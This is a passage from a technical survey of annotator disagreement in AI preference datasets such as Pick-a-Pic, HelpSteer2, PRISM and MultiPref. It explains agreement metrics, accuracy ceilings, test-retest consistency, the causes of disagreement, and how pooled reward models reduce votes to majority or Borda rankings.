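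The other two sets contain no disagreements in 2,714 pairs. At the training set's rate they would contain about 150, so their absence is not due to chance, unless the training set's disagreements come from a handful of prompts.

Deduplication by prompt can't explain the zeros. Kirstain and colleagues kept only one choice per prompt in their 500-example validation and test sets, but those sets are too small to contain the pairs that Chen and colleagues counted. Hugging Face also lists larger versions, with 17,439 validation examples and 14,073 test examples, which are not limited to one choice per prompt. Removing banned users and unsuitable prompts can't explain the zeros either, because the team did this before dividing the data, so it should have affected all three sets alike.

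For the validation and test sets only, the team also made sure that a "unique user" had created each prompt. If this means that nobody else had written the same prompt, two people would have had little chance to judge the same pair. The overlaps would then probably be single choices recorded under two IDs, which would always agree. The training set could contain such duplicates too, in which case real users agreed less than 94.4% of the time. But the phrase may only mean that no user supplied more than one of the selected prompts, which would not explain the zeros.

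The released data could help settle this. If matching records have almost the same timestamp, they are probably duplicates. Hugging Face's *Pick a Pic* page offers a separate dataset of the rankings that users submitted, which could show whether processing removed any disagreements.

Until someone makes these checks, the count is weak evidence that people agree about images. If Pick-a-Pic's test set has no conflict pairs, meaning pairs on which two real people chose opposite images, it also can't show whether a per-person reward model correctly predicts those opposite choices.

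### The datasets compared

The agreement figures below measure different things, so they do not rank the datasets from most to least reliable.

| Dataset | Who judged | Judgements per pair | Do user IDs survive? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | App users, on their own prompts | Usually 1 | Yes | Experts predicted users' answers with a score of 68.0% (baseline 56.8%); 94.4% on repeated training pairs, possibly inflated by duplicates |
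| ImageReward | Hired and trained annotators | Usually 1, checked by an inspector | No | 65.3% between annotators; 71.2% between researchers |
| HPD v1 | Discord users | 1 | No | None reported |
| HPD v2 | Hired annotators | 10, according to Ma and colleagues | No | 59.9% convergence |
| HPD v3, new pairs | Annotators who passed the artists' test | 9–19 | Not stated | 76.5% convergence |
| HPD v3, Midjourney pairs | Midjourney users | 1 | Not stated | None reported |

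## How is disagreement measured, and what does an agreement rate show?

Annotators in OpenAI's 2020 summary study agreed with each other 72% of the time. The agreement rate doesn't show how much of the other 28% came from carelessness, changes of mind or lasting differences in taste. Other measures of disagreement can't separate these causes either, unless researchers ask the same person the same question twice.

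### Agreement rates and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which two annotators choose the same output. When more than two annotators judge the same two outputs, researchers usually average over every pair of annotators.

Some papers instead report the share of pairs on which at least one annotator dissents, which rises with the number of people who judge each pair. If about 83% of people prefer one output, two people will disagree 28% of the time, but there will be at least one dissenter 42% of the time among three people and 60% of the time among five. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a collection of chatbot responses with four annotators per pair. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports at least one dissenter on 49% of comparisons among the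 five busiest Reddit annotators. Neither figure is comparable with OpenAI's 28%.

Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement rate for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators choose each of two options half the time, they agree by chance on 50% of pairs. An agreement rate of 72% then gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.44, so agreement is 44% of the way from chance to perfect.

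Kappa can mislead when one option is much more popular than the other. Suppose two annotators compare human-written summaries with those of a weak model, and each prefers the human one 90% of the time. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If the annotators agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, the same as for 72% agreement when each option is chosen half the time. Kappa also depends on how researchers label the options. If they shuffle the order and record "left" or "right" instead of "human" or "model", each option receives about half the choices, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

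When annotators also rate how strongly they prefer a response, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The usual weight is the square of the distance between two answers. On a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), answers of −1 and 1 are two points apart, and so are answers of 1 and 3. If the weights come from these scores, both disagreements count equally, even though only the annotators who answered −1 and 1 prefer different responses.

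### How filtering raises kappa

Kappa may also be high because researchers have already removed the disagreement from the data. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), one of several HelpSteer preference datasets published by the chip company NVIDIA, three to five people judged each pair of responses on the scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa of their raw answers was 0.489.

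The team then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. For example, a pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the three most similar answers, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This raised kappa to 0.843. The team also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878.

Keeping the most similar answers can create agreement where there was none. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three will choose the same one, so the three most similar choices always agree perfectly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same method on a larger dataset and reported a kappa of 0.890. They credit the filtering for part of this result, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The figure from before the filtering,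 0.489 for HelpSteer2, is the useful one for judging how often people disagree.

Agreement also depends on whether annotators compare responses directly or rate them separately. The HelpSteer2 annotators also rated each response from 1 to 5. When Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the differences between these ratings, the weighted kappa was 0.389. Agreement dropped similarly when experts judged images. Separate ratings lose some information because two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is better. Among HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of cases.

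### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if each person judges only some of the pairs:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

With 72% agreement between two balanced options, alpha is 1 − 0.28/0.5 = 0.44, the same as kappa. The two can differ in more complicated cases, because alpha lets researchers choose how far apart to count two answers.

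Zhang and colleagues used both kappa and alpha to measure how well three of them agreed when sorting disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, such as length and formatting. Kappa counted two answers as a match only if they listed exactly the same causes, while alpha gave partial credit for overlapping lists. On the MultiPref examples, kappa was 0.59 and alpha was 0.68. An alpha value therefore means little unless the researchers say how they measured the distance between answers.

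### The entropy of a soft label

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose a response, rather than only which response won. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by averaging the annotators' votes, with 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. If three of four annotators choose the first response, its soft label is 0.75.

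Entropy turns that share into a measure of how divided people are about a single pair. For a share p, it is

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all annotators prefer the same output and 1 when they split evenly. A 70–30 split gives 0.88, so entropy can be close to its maximum even when one output has a clear lead.

Entropy calculated from only a few annotators' votes tends to be too low. With one annotator, it is always 0. If three people judge a pair on which the whole population splits 70–30, they will be unanimous 37% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and will split two to one the rest of the time, which gives 0.92. The average is 0.58, below the true value of 0.88. The same pairs will therefore seem less divided with three annotators each than with ten.

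### Agreement depends on the options

Annotators can only disagree about differences that appear in the outputs they compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if a model writes only secular replies, this disagreement will not appear in the data.

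Researchers tested 21 language models on a set of everyday prompts. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred. A high agreement rate may therefore mean only that the responses did not differ on the things people disagree about.

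A forced choice can also exaggerate disagreement, since two people who would be happy with either response may still choose different ones. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three of them rated the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

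Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% figure as a sign that different cultural and historical viewpoints make different responses valid. Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The figure alone doesn't show that such viewpoints are the reason. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. But the study shows that people often find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

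### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits how well a pooled reward model can predict choices, because the model has to make the same prediction for everyone. Suppose that a share p of people prefer the more popular output in a pair. Two people chosen at random agree if both prefer it or both prefer the alternative, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A pooled model's accuracy ceiling is p, the probability that it is right when it always predicts the more popular output.

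If every pair splits in the same proportions, the agreement rate determines the ceiling. Setting p² + (1 − p)² equal to 0.72 and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.72 − 1)) / 2 = 0.83

A pooled model could then predict at most 83% of choices. It can match an annotator's choices more often than another annotator does, because it always predicts the majority choice, while an annotator sometimes holds the minority view.

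Real pairs don't all divide people in the same proportion. At the opposite extreme, people would be unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the other 56%. Two annotators would agree on all of the unanimous pairs and, on average, half of the divided ones, which again gives an agreement rate of 44% + 28% = 72%. But a pooled model could do no better than chance on the divided pairs, so its maximum accuracy would also be 72%.

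Every other mixture of pairs with 72% agreement has a ceiling between these two values. The ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate, because p is never less than p² + (1 − p)² when p is at least one half. A model that predicts 75% of choices might therefore be close to its limit or eight points below it. For ImageReward, whose annotators agreed on 65.3% of image pairs, the same calculation gives a ceiling between 65% and 78%.

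Having three people judge each pair would not narrow this range, because all three would agree on 58% of pairs in both of the extreme cases above. With four people, two-to-two splits would occur on 12% of pairs if every pair divides 83–17, but on 21% if pairs are either unanimous or evenly divided.

The ceiling also depends on what the model has to predict. The figures above are for predicting the choice of one randomly selected person. If the model instead has to predict the majority choice of three people, and people split 83–17 on every pair, the ceiling rises from 83% to 92%. Removing close votes from the test raises it further. A reward model can therefore score above 83% on such a test without being any better at predicting individuals.

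### Noise or taste?

As with the 70–30 vote between two summaries, two different populations can produce the same totals. In one, the wavering population, everyone chooses output A with probability 0.83 each time they see a pair. In the other, the divided population, 83% of people always choose A and 17% always choose B.

| | Wavering population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 72% | 72% |
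| Entropy of the soft label | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 72% | 100% |
| Ceiling for a pooled model | 83% | 83% |
| Ceiling for a per-person model | 83% | 100% |

Kappa and alpha would also be the same in both populations, since they adjust for chance agreement and don't measure whether a person's choices are stable. Asking a thousand annotators about each pair would give researchers a very precise estimate of the 83% who choose A, but they still wouldn't know which population they were studying.

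The difference appears only in test–retest consistency, or how often an annotator gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. In the wavering population, a person disagrees with their own earlier answer as often as with another annotator's, so knowing who is choosing doesn't help predict the choice. In the divided population, a per-person model could in principle predict every choice.

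Real annotators probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that two people agree 72% of the time and one person repeats an answer 86% of the time. People then disagree with themselves on 14% of pairs and with each other on 28%, so inconsistency accounts for half of the disagreement, and lasting differences between people account for the rest. In general,

consistency − agreement = 2 × the variance between people in their probability of choosing A

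averaged over pairs. The gap is zero if everyone has the same probability of choosing A on each pair, and grows as people's probabilities spread apart.

This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. If the second question comes a few minutes after the first, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, so noise will be counted as taste. If it comes a year later, their taste may have changed.

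Dong and colleagues estimate how much a dataset could gain from per-person models by subtracting a pooled model's accuracy from people's consistency. They call this gap the "room for personalization". The idea is sensible, but a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who chooses A nine times out of ten repeats their answer only 82% of the time, yet a model that always predicts A for that person is right 90% of the time. In the wavering population, consistency is 72% and the pooled ceiling is 83%, so the room for personalization would be negative.

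Dong and colleagues' table comparing datasets has a question mark for the consistency of the Reddit annotators. The other two datasets contain constructed disagreement, meaning conflicting preferences that researchers assign by rule or simulate, so consistency is perfect by design. The team suggests that real people's consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, based on the range that survey researchers consider desirable for Cronbach's alpha. But Cronbach's alpha measures whether people's answers to different questions on the same subject correlate, not how often they would repeat a choice.

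Even if people were perfectly consistent, a per-person model might not work. It can reach the 100% ceiling in the table only if people's choices on some pairs help predict their choices on others. The 17% who always choose B on one pair might have nothing else in common, and then their other choices would not help predict that one.

### What a dataset needs to record

Researchers need four things from a dataset to find out whether per-person models could help. Annotator IDs show which choices came from the same person. Several judgements per pair show how much people disagree, and four or more begin to show whether the disagreement is concentrated on a few pairs. Many pairs per person let researchers learn someone's taste from some choices and test the result on others. Asking the same person a question more than once lets them separate lasting taste from inconsistency.

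The table compares five datasets of chatbot responses on these points. Each has some of what researchers need, but none appears to include repeat answers from the same person to the same question.

| Dataset | Annotator IDs | People per comparison | Comparisons per person | Repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | 1 | 19 (median) | No |
| MultiPref | Unclear | 4 | About 225 (average) | None reported |
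| HelpSteer2 | Unclear | 3–5 | About 75 (average) | None reported |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Unclear | 3–5, of which 3 are kept | Roughly 20–30 (estimated average) | None reported |
| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) | None reported |

PRISM has the most detailed information about its annotators. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave, then usually had six conversations each, with models drawn from a set of 21. They rated up to four responses to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score, and continued with the model they had rated highest. The team deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a good response. Anonymous IDs link all 68,371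 ratings to participants' profiles.

Participants in PRISM wrote their own messages, as Pick-a-Pic's users did, so the dataset doesn't show how often two people would disagree about the same responses. Two participants might seem to have different tastes only because one asked about abortion and the other about holidays.

Several people judged every pair in MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). MultiPref's 189 annotators also judged far more pairs each than PRISM's participants did. Both datasets originally included only the combined result for each pair, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual judgements with the creators' support. These are enough to calculate agreement rates and soft labels, but it is unclear whether they include annotator IDs.

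HelpSteer3-Preference is larger, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but it excludes pairs on which even the three most similar answers were far apart. The paper suggests that such disagreement arose because the task was too subjective or because annotators overlooked something important. A per-person model might help with subjective tasks, so the filter may remove some of the most useful pairs for studying one.

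Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta released alongside their survey, comes closest to meeting all four needs. Its 3,603 annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and made 233,319 choices, each from a set of four responses. Annotators wrote some prompts themselves and others came from a shared list, so the data contain both requests people actually make and disagreements about the same responses. For the opening prompt, a model wrote three of the four responses together so that they would reflect different values. This makes disagreements easier to find, but the agreement rate will probably be lower than it would be for a chatbot's ordinary responses. The team calls it the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompts, although MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also had several annotators per prompt and came earlier.

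Newer projects have focused on covering more of the world. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset about people's values, has around 18,000 entries each for India and Brazil. It leaves PRISM out of its comparisons on the grounds that PRISM is too Western and too narrow in the values it captures. Wider coverage can reveal disagreements that a Western sample would miss, but researchers still need to repeat questions to find out how stable people's preferences are.

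*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years. When they saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But they wrote new messages and judged new models, so the study can't show whether they would have made the same choices again. It also compared each person's ratings of four conversations with their ranking of the same four, and the top-rated conversation was also ranked first 68.8% of the time. This comparison checks consistency between two ways of answering within one session, and some of the mismatches may come from the change of format.

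Asking annotators some of the same questions again need not take much extra work. If they answered 500 questions twice and matched their earlier answers 80% of the time, the margin of error on that rate would be about 3.5 percentage points, provided the questions were spread over enough people. In a dataset the size of MultiPref, which has about 40,000 judgements, the 500 extra answers would add just over 1% to the work.

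## Why do annotators disagree, and what do rubrics and screening remove?

Asking people the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement lasts, but not why they disagreed. Developers need to know why, because better checking would fix some disagreements, clearer instructions would fix others, and a per-person reward model can learn from only some of them.

### Four causes

Some disagreements are mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe one from PRISM. A model repeated a participant's message word for word, and the participant scored this response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The participant probably hadn't read the response properly when they gave it 47.

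Other judgements are unstable. Another PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same neutral reply 87 once and 54 another time. The reply could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. A per-person model could learn that this participant is torn, but not whether their next score will be higher or lower.

When a task is unclear, annotators judge different things. One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described what the server does, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Annotators could disagree only because they had different ideas of what the user wanted, which one more sentence in the prompt would have made clear.

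Finally, people have lasting differences in taste or values. When somebody asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. A person who always wants short answers would choose the shorter one, and would choose it again if asked a month later.

These causes can overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each annotator could apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question wouldn't expose the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question before personalising the model. But someone who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may also want support, and a per-person model could predict their choices whether or not they do.

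### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out what annotators disagreed about. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a strong preference. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the HelpSteer2 preferences come from separate ratings of each response. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

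The team identified ten categories of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three authors then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset to see how well they agreed. A pair could have several causes, so the shares below total more than 100%.

| Class | Category | Example of the difference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Describing a database server or acting as one | 20% | 22% |
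| Response style | Verbosity | 356 or 53 words about necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | A numbered list or headings for two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Rejecting physical discipline for pets or listing "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
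| | Capabilities | Declining a garbled sum or attempting it | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | Helping with a game about overthrowing the US government, or not | 5% | 4% |
| | Refuse or refuse | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken outputs and other errors | A wrong method for a maths problem | 14% | 24% |

These shares come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, so a figure of 20% has a margin of error of at least 6 points. Even so, the large gap on safety is informative. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection about harmful requests, which gives annotators more refusals to disagree about. The mix of causes therefore depends on which prompts the developers chose.

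Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors, but the table can't establish this.

The taxonomy has no category for careless annotators. "Errors" refers to faults in the responses, which one annotator might notice and another might miss or forgive. The authors inferred every cause from the responses and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. If two annotators had chosen between the necklace answers at random and disagreed, the authors could still have listed length as the cause, because one answer had 356 words and the other had 53.

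The team also sorted only disputed pairs. If responses differ in length just as often when annotators agree, length doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Sorting a sample of undisputed pairs the same way would have tested this.

The analysis uses one judgement per person for each pair, so it can't distinguish a lasting preference for short answers from a passing one. But it does make it hard to assume that every minority vote is a mistake, since most disputed pairs gave people something reasonable to disagree about.

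### Do people agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many of these answers are preferences at all. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

The team looked for the same problem in two AI datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The team searched each dataset for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted the two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. The median participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

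The team chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. That threshold is easy to cross, since about a third of differences would exceed it if they followed a bell curve. PRISM's participants also used a slider that didn't show them the number. When Ghafouri and colleagues raised the threshold to two of each person's own standard deviations, using a broader set of similar prompts, the overall rate of conflict fell from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

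A larger problem is that responses to similar prompts don't always deserve equal scores. PRISM participants rated responses, but the search matched only prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 conflicts more closely and found that only 65 involved the same response. In the other 71, the participant had scored two different responses differently, which is what participants were asked to do.

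The 56.4% figure probably has the same problem on a larger scale. The main text reports 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (20%), but an appendix reports 24,138 among 43,933 (55%), and the median is close to the appendix's rate. PRISM's 1,500 participants each had six conversations, with up to four responses to each opening message. Each person could therefore produce 36 pairs of different responses to the same message, for a total of 54,000, so most of the 43,933 pairs could be of this kind.

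A stricter check leaves 44 conflicts in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person sent "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as cases where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. But 18 of the 25 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, where few people would have a preference.

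Even these cases may exaggerate how often people would reverse a choice. Participants rated several responses to an opening message together, so a plain greeting could score well beside a rude one and badly beside a warmer one. Someone who scores two responses 60 and 40 on one day and 80 and 60 on another still prefers the first, even though both scores changed by 20 points. The team also analysed only the conflicts and didn't report how often people gave identical responses similar scores, so the 44 cases show that instability exists but can't be used to calculate a test–retest rate.

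The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts equivalent in three pairs and one prompt more harmful in the other four. For example, they considered it worse to ask what personal details a school keeps about its pupils than to ask how it records grades. By the definitions in their appendix, annotators scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The 15-point rule counts all of these as conflicts, so in at least 44% of the 240 conflicts, annotators gave the answer the team expected.

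The three equivalent pairs offer better evidence. On these, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Two of the prompts asked how to take an app apart to find its security flaws. Their average harm scores were 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. The shifts must have gone in both directions, so it is hard to argue that one prompt sounded worse to everybody. Some of this instability is probably real, although rating how harmful a request is differs from choosing between two outputs.

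People's choices can also be unstable when they like both options. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted more than one of the three responses in 70% of 321 judgements. On 41% of prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so picking a single winner would have meant breaking the tie arbitrarily.

One of their prompts was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career demands. If those two had been forced to pick one response, their choice might have varied from day to day.

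### What a rubric measures

Rubrics, the written criteria annotators judge by, can reduce disagreement caused by unclear tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that a strict rubric "essentially crowdsources the criteria" its authors wrote down, when the aim was to learn what people prefer.

This could happen with ImageReward, whose instructions usually rank fidelity and harmlessness above matching the prompt. An annotator who cares most about the match has to set that preference aside, so their choice reflects how they understood the rules. If everyone follows the rules perfectly, a per-person model trained on their choices can learn nothing about their tastes.

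Rubrics have not eliminated disagreement. Even the researchers who wrote OpenAI's instructions for judging summaries agreed only 73% of the time, perhaps because people had to decide for themselves how to weigh the listed qualities.

Some evidence suggests that instruction and training narrowed the differences. Adjusted for chance, agreement between two annotators of Reddit summaries rose from 0.28 in OpenAI's first study to 0.44 in the more closely supervised second one. But the summaries and the form of the question also changed, and the rise could reflect less carelessness as well as less variety of taste. Chen and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would give the same pairs to two groups, one with a rubric and one without, and repeat some questions in both.

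A rubric is also legitimate when a developer wants people to do a defined task well. A hospital that needs accurate summaries of medical records has good reason to instruct annotators to disregard their fondness for lively prose. OpenAI's rubric likewise suited its purpose, because the researchers wanted annotators to apply the researchers' standard.

Chen and colleagues' objection is stronger when researchers reuse such data to study how tastes differ, as they have with the Reddit comparisons. If a per-person model gains little on those comparisons, people may mostly like the same summaries, or the annotators may have learned to judge by OpenAI's criteria instead of their own.

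### Whom a hiring test removes

Chen and colleagues make a related objection to hiring annotators with a test of agreement, which OpenAI and ImageReward's team both did. Such a test can remove careful people with unusual tastes, and the pass mark determines how many.

Suppose applicants must match the recorded answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs, the pass mark for HPS v3. One applicant has a settled taste that differs from the recorded answers on 30% of pairs. Another shares the taste behind those answers but clicks the wrong button 30% of the time. Both match 70% of the answers on average, so each has a 24% chance of passing, compared with 96% for an applicant who matches 90%. If 20% of applicants have the unusual taste and the rest match 90%, people with the unusual taste will make up only about 6% of those who pass.

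Asking the same question more than once would distinguish the first two applicants. The one with settled taste would give the same answer every time, while the careless one would do so only 58% of the time. A developer who wants to remove careless annotators but keep varied tastes should therefore screen applicants by how consistently they answer repeated questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, so that everyone answers 15 to 20 questions twice. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. That many repeats are enough to catch people who answer more or less at random, but too few to rank the others precisely, because a consistency of 80% measured on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points.

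Developers probably can't avoid this problem by screening annotators by background. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. They also note that some annotators who had passed attention checks still gave inconsistent scores.

Screening annotators for consistency can also shift the ratings, depending on how researchers measure consistency. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the team compared how widely each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, drawing only from this half changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 17 prompts.

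Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgements bias the pooled result towards leniency. But under their measure, people also count as consistent if they score every privacy request near 90, and as less consistent if they score mild requests differently from serious ones. Screening on this measure could remove some of the annotators who draw the finest distinctions.

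## What does a single reward model learn when people disagree?

Disagreement that remains after rubrics and hiring tests goes into the training data, and a single reward model trained on the pooled data must still give each output one score. With only two outputs to compare, the scores follow the majority. With three or more, they follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which can rank an output second even if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Neither rule always favours the output that benefits people most on average.

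### Two outputs: the scores follow the vote

In the earlier example of 70 votes for output A and 30 for output B, training led the model to predict a 70% chance of choosing A. The same holds for any share p of votes for A. If d is A's score minus B's, the model's predicted probability of choosing A is σ(d). The slope of the average loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p. A therefore scores higher than B whenever it gets more than half the votes.

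Li and colleagues prove this as a lemma and describe pooled training as majority voting. The scores still reflect the size of the majority, since a 51% vote produces a gap of 0.04 between the two responses' scores and a 99% vote produces a gap of 4.6. That information is lost only when a developer uses the scores to pick a winner.

The lemma requires many votes on the same pair. With a single vote, the share is 0 or 100% and the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so in practice the model's prediction approximates the vote share across similar pairs.

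A second lemma from Li and colleagues shows who loses most. Suppose annotators form two groups, and the larger one makes up a share m. If the groups choose A with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the pooled prediction is m × P₁ + (1 − m) × P₂, which differs from each group's true probability by

error for the larger group = (1 − m) × |P₁ − P₂|

error for the smaller group = m × |P₁ − P₂|

If 70% of annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other 30% choose it 20% of the time, the model predicts that A is chosen 69% of the time. This is 21 percentage points too low for the larger group and 49 points too high for the smaller one. If the larger group grows to 90% of annotators, the error for the smaller group rises to 63 points.

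This result requires exactly two groups. Suppose 40% of people never choose A, 30% choose it half the time and 30% always choose it. The pooled prediction is 45%, which is 5 points off for the undecided group but 45 points off for the largest one.

### Votes and average benefit can point in opposite directions

A vote records which output people prefer but says little about how much they care. Let 60% of people favour A by a score gap of 2, and 40% favour B by a gap of 4. The average gap favours B:

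0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time, so the vote favours A:

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

The two differ because the logistic curve flattens out. Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the preferred output only from 88% to 98%, so someone with a lot at stake has only slightly more influence than someone with a clear but modest preference.

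*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their choices would mention the grant less often. Most users would benefit slightly, while poorer ones would miss information they need to afford college.

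These examples assume that score gaps measure benefit on the same scale for everyone. But a gap of 4 means only that someone chooses B 98% of the time. They might do so because B matters a lot to them, or because they are careful and the difference is easy to see. If gaps mostly reflect carefulness, the average gap isn't the average benefit, and there is less reason to prefer it to the vote.

Even if gaps measure benefit, better training on the same votes can't recover the average. If everyone preferred A by a gap of 0.143, A would also receive 53.6% of the vote, but it would be the better choice on average. The two populations produce identical data even though the right decision for one is wrong for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result for annotators who always choose the output they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali,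 Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any continuous rule that connects scores to choices, including Bradley–Terry. Both results assume that nobody knows which choices came from the same person.

### Several outputs: the Borda count

The vote-share lemma assumes that training can set the reward gap for each pair separately. With three outputs it can't, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

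Suppose 70% of people choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 60% choose A over C. To match the first two results, a reward model would have to score A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C, but it would then predict that 84% choose A over C. If annotators judge each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. With these scores, the model predicts 60%, 60% and 70% for the three pairs, which is wrong by about ten percentage points on each.

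The reward model does get each output's total right. A's real vote shares add up to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and its predicted shares to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The totals for B and C match too. The totals always match where the loss is lowest, because the slope of the loss with respect to an output's score is zero only when the output's total predicted wins equal its total real wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, the average share of votes an output wins against the other outputs. If the model scores A higher than B, it predicts that A will win a larger share of the votes than B against any third output, and more than half against B itself. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and since predicted totals match the real ones, A's Borda count is higher too.

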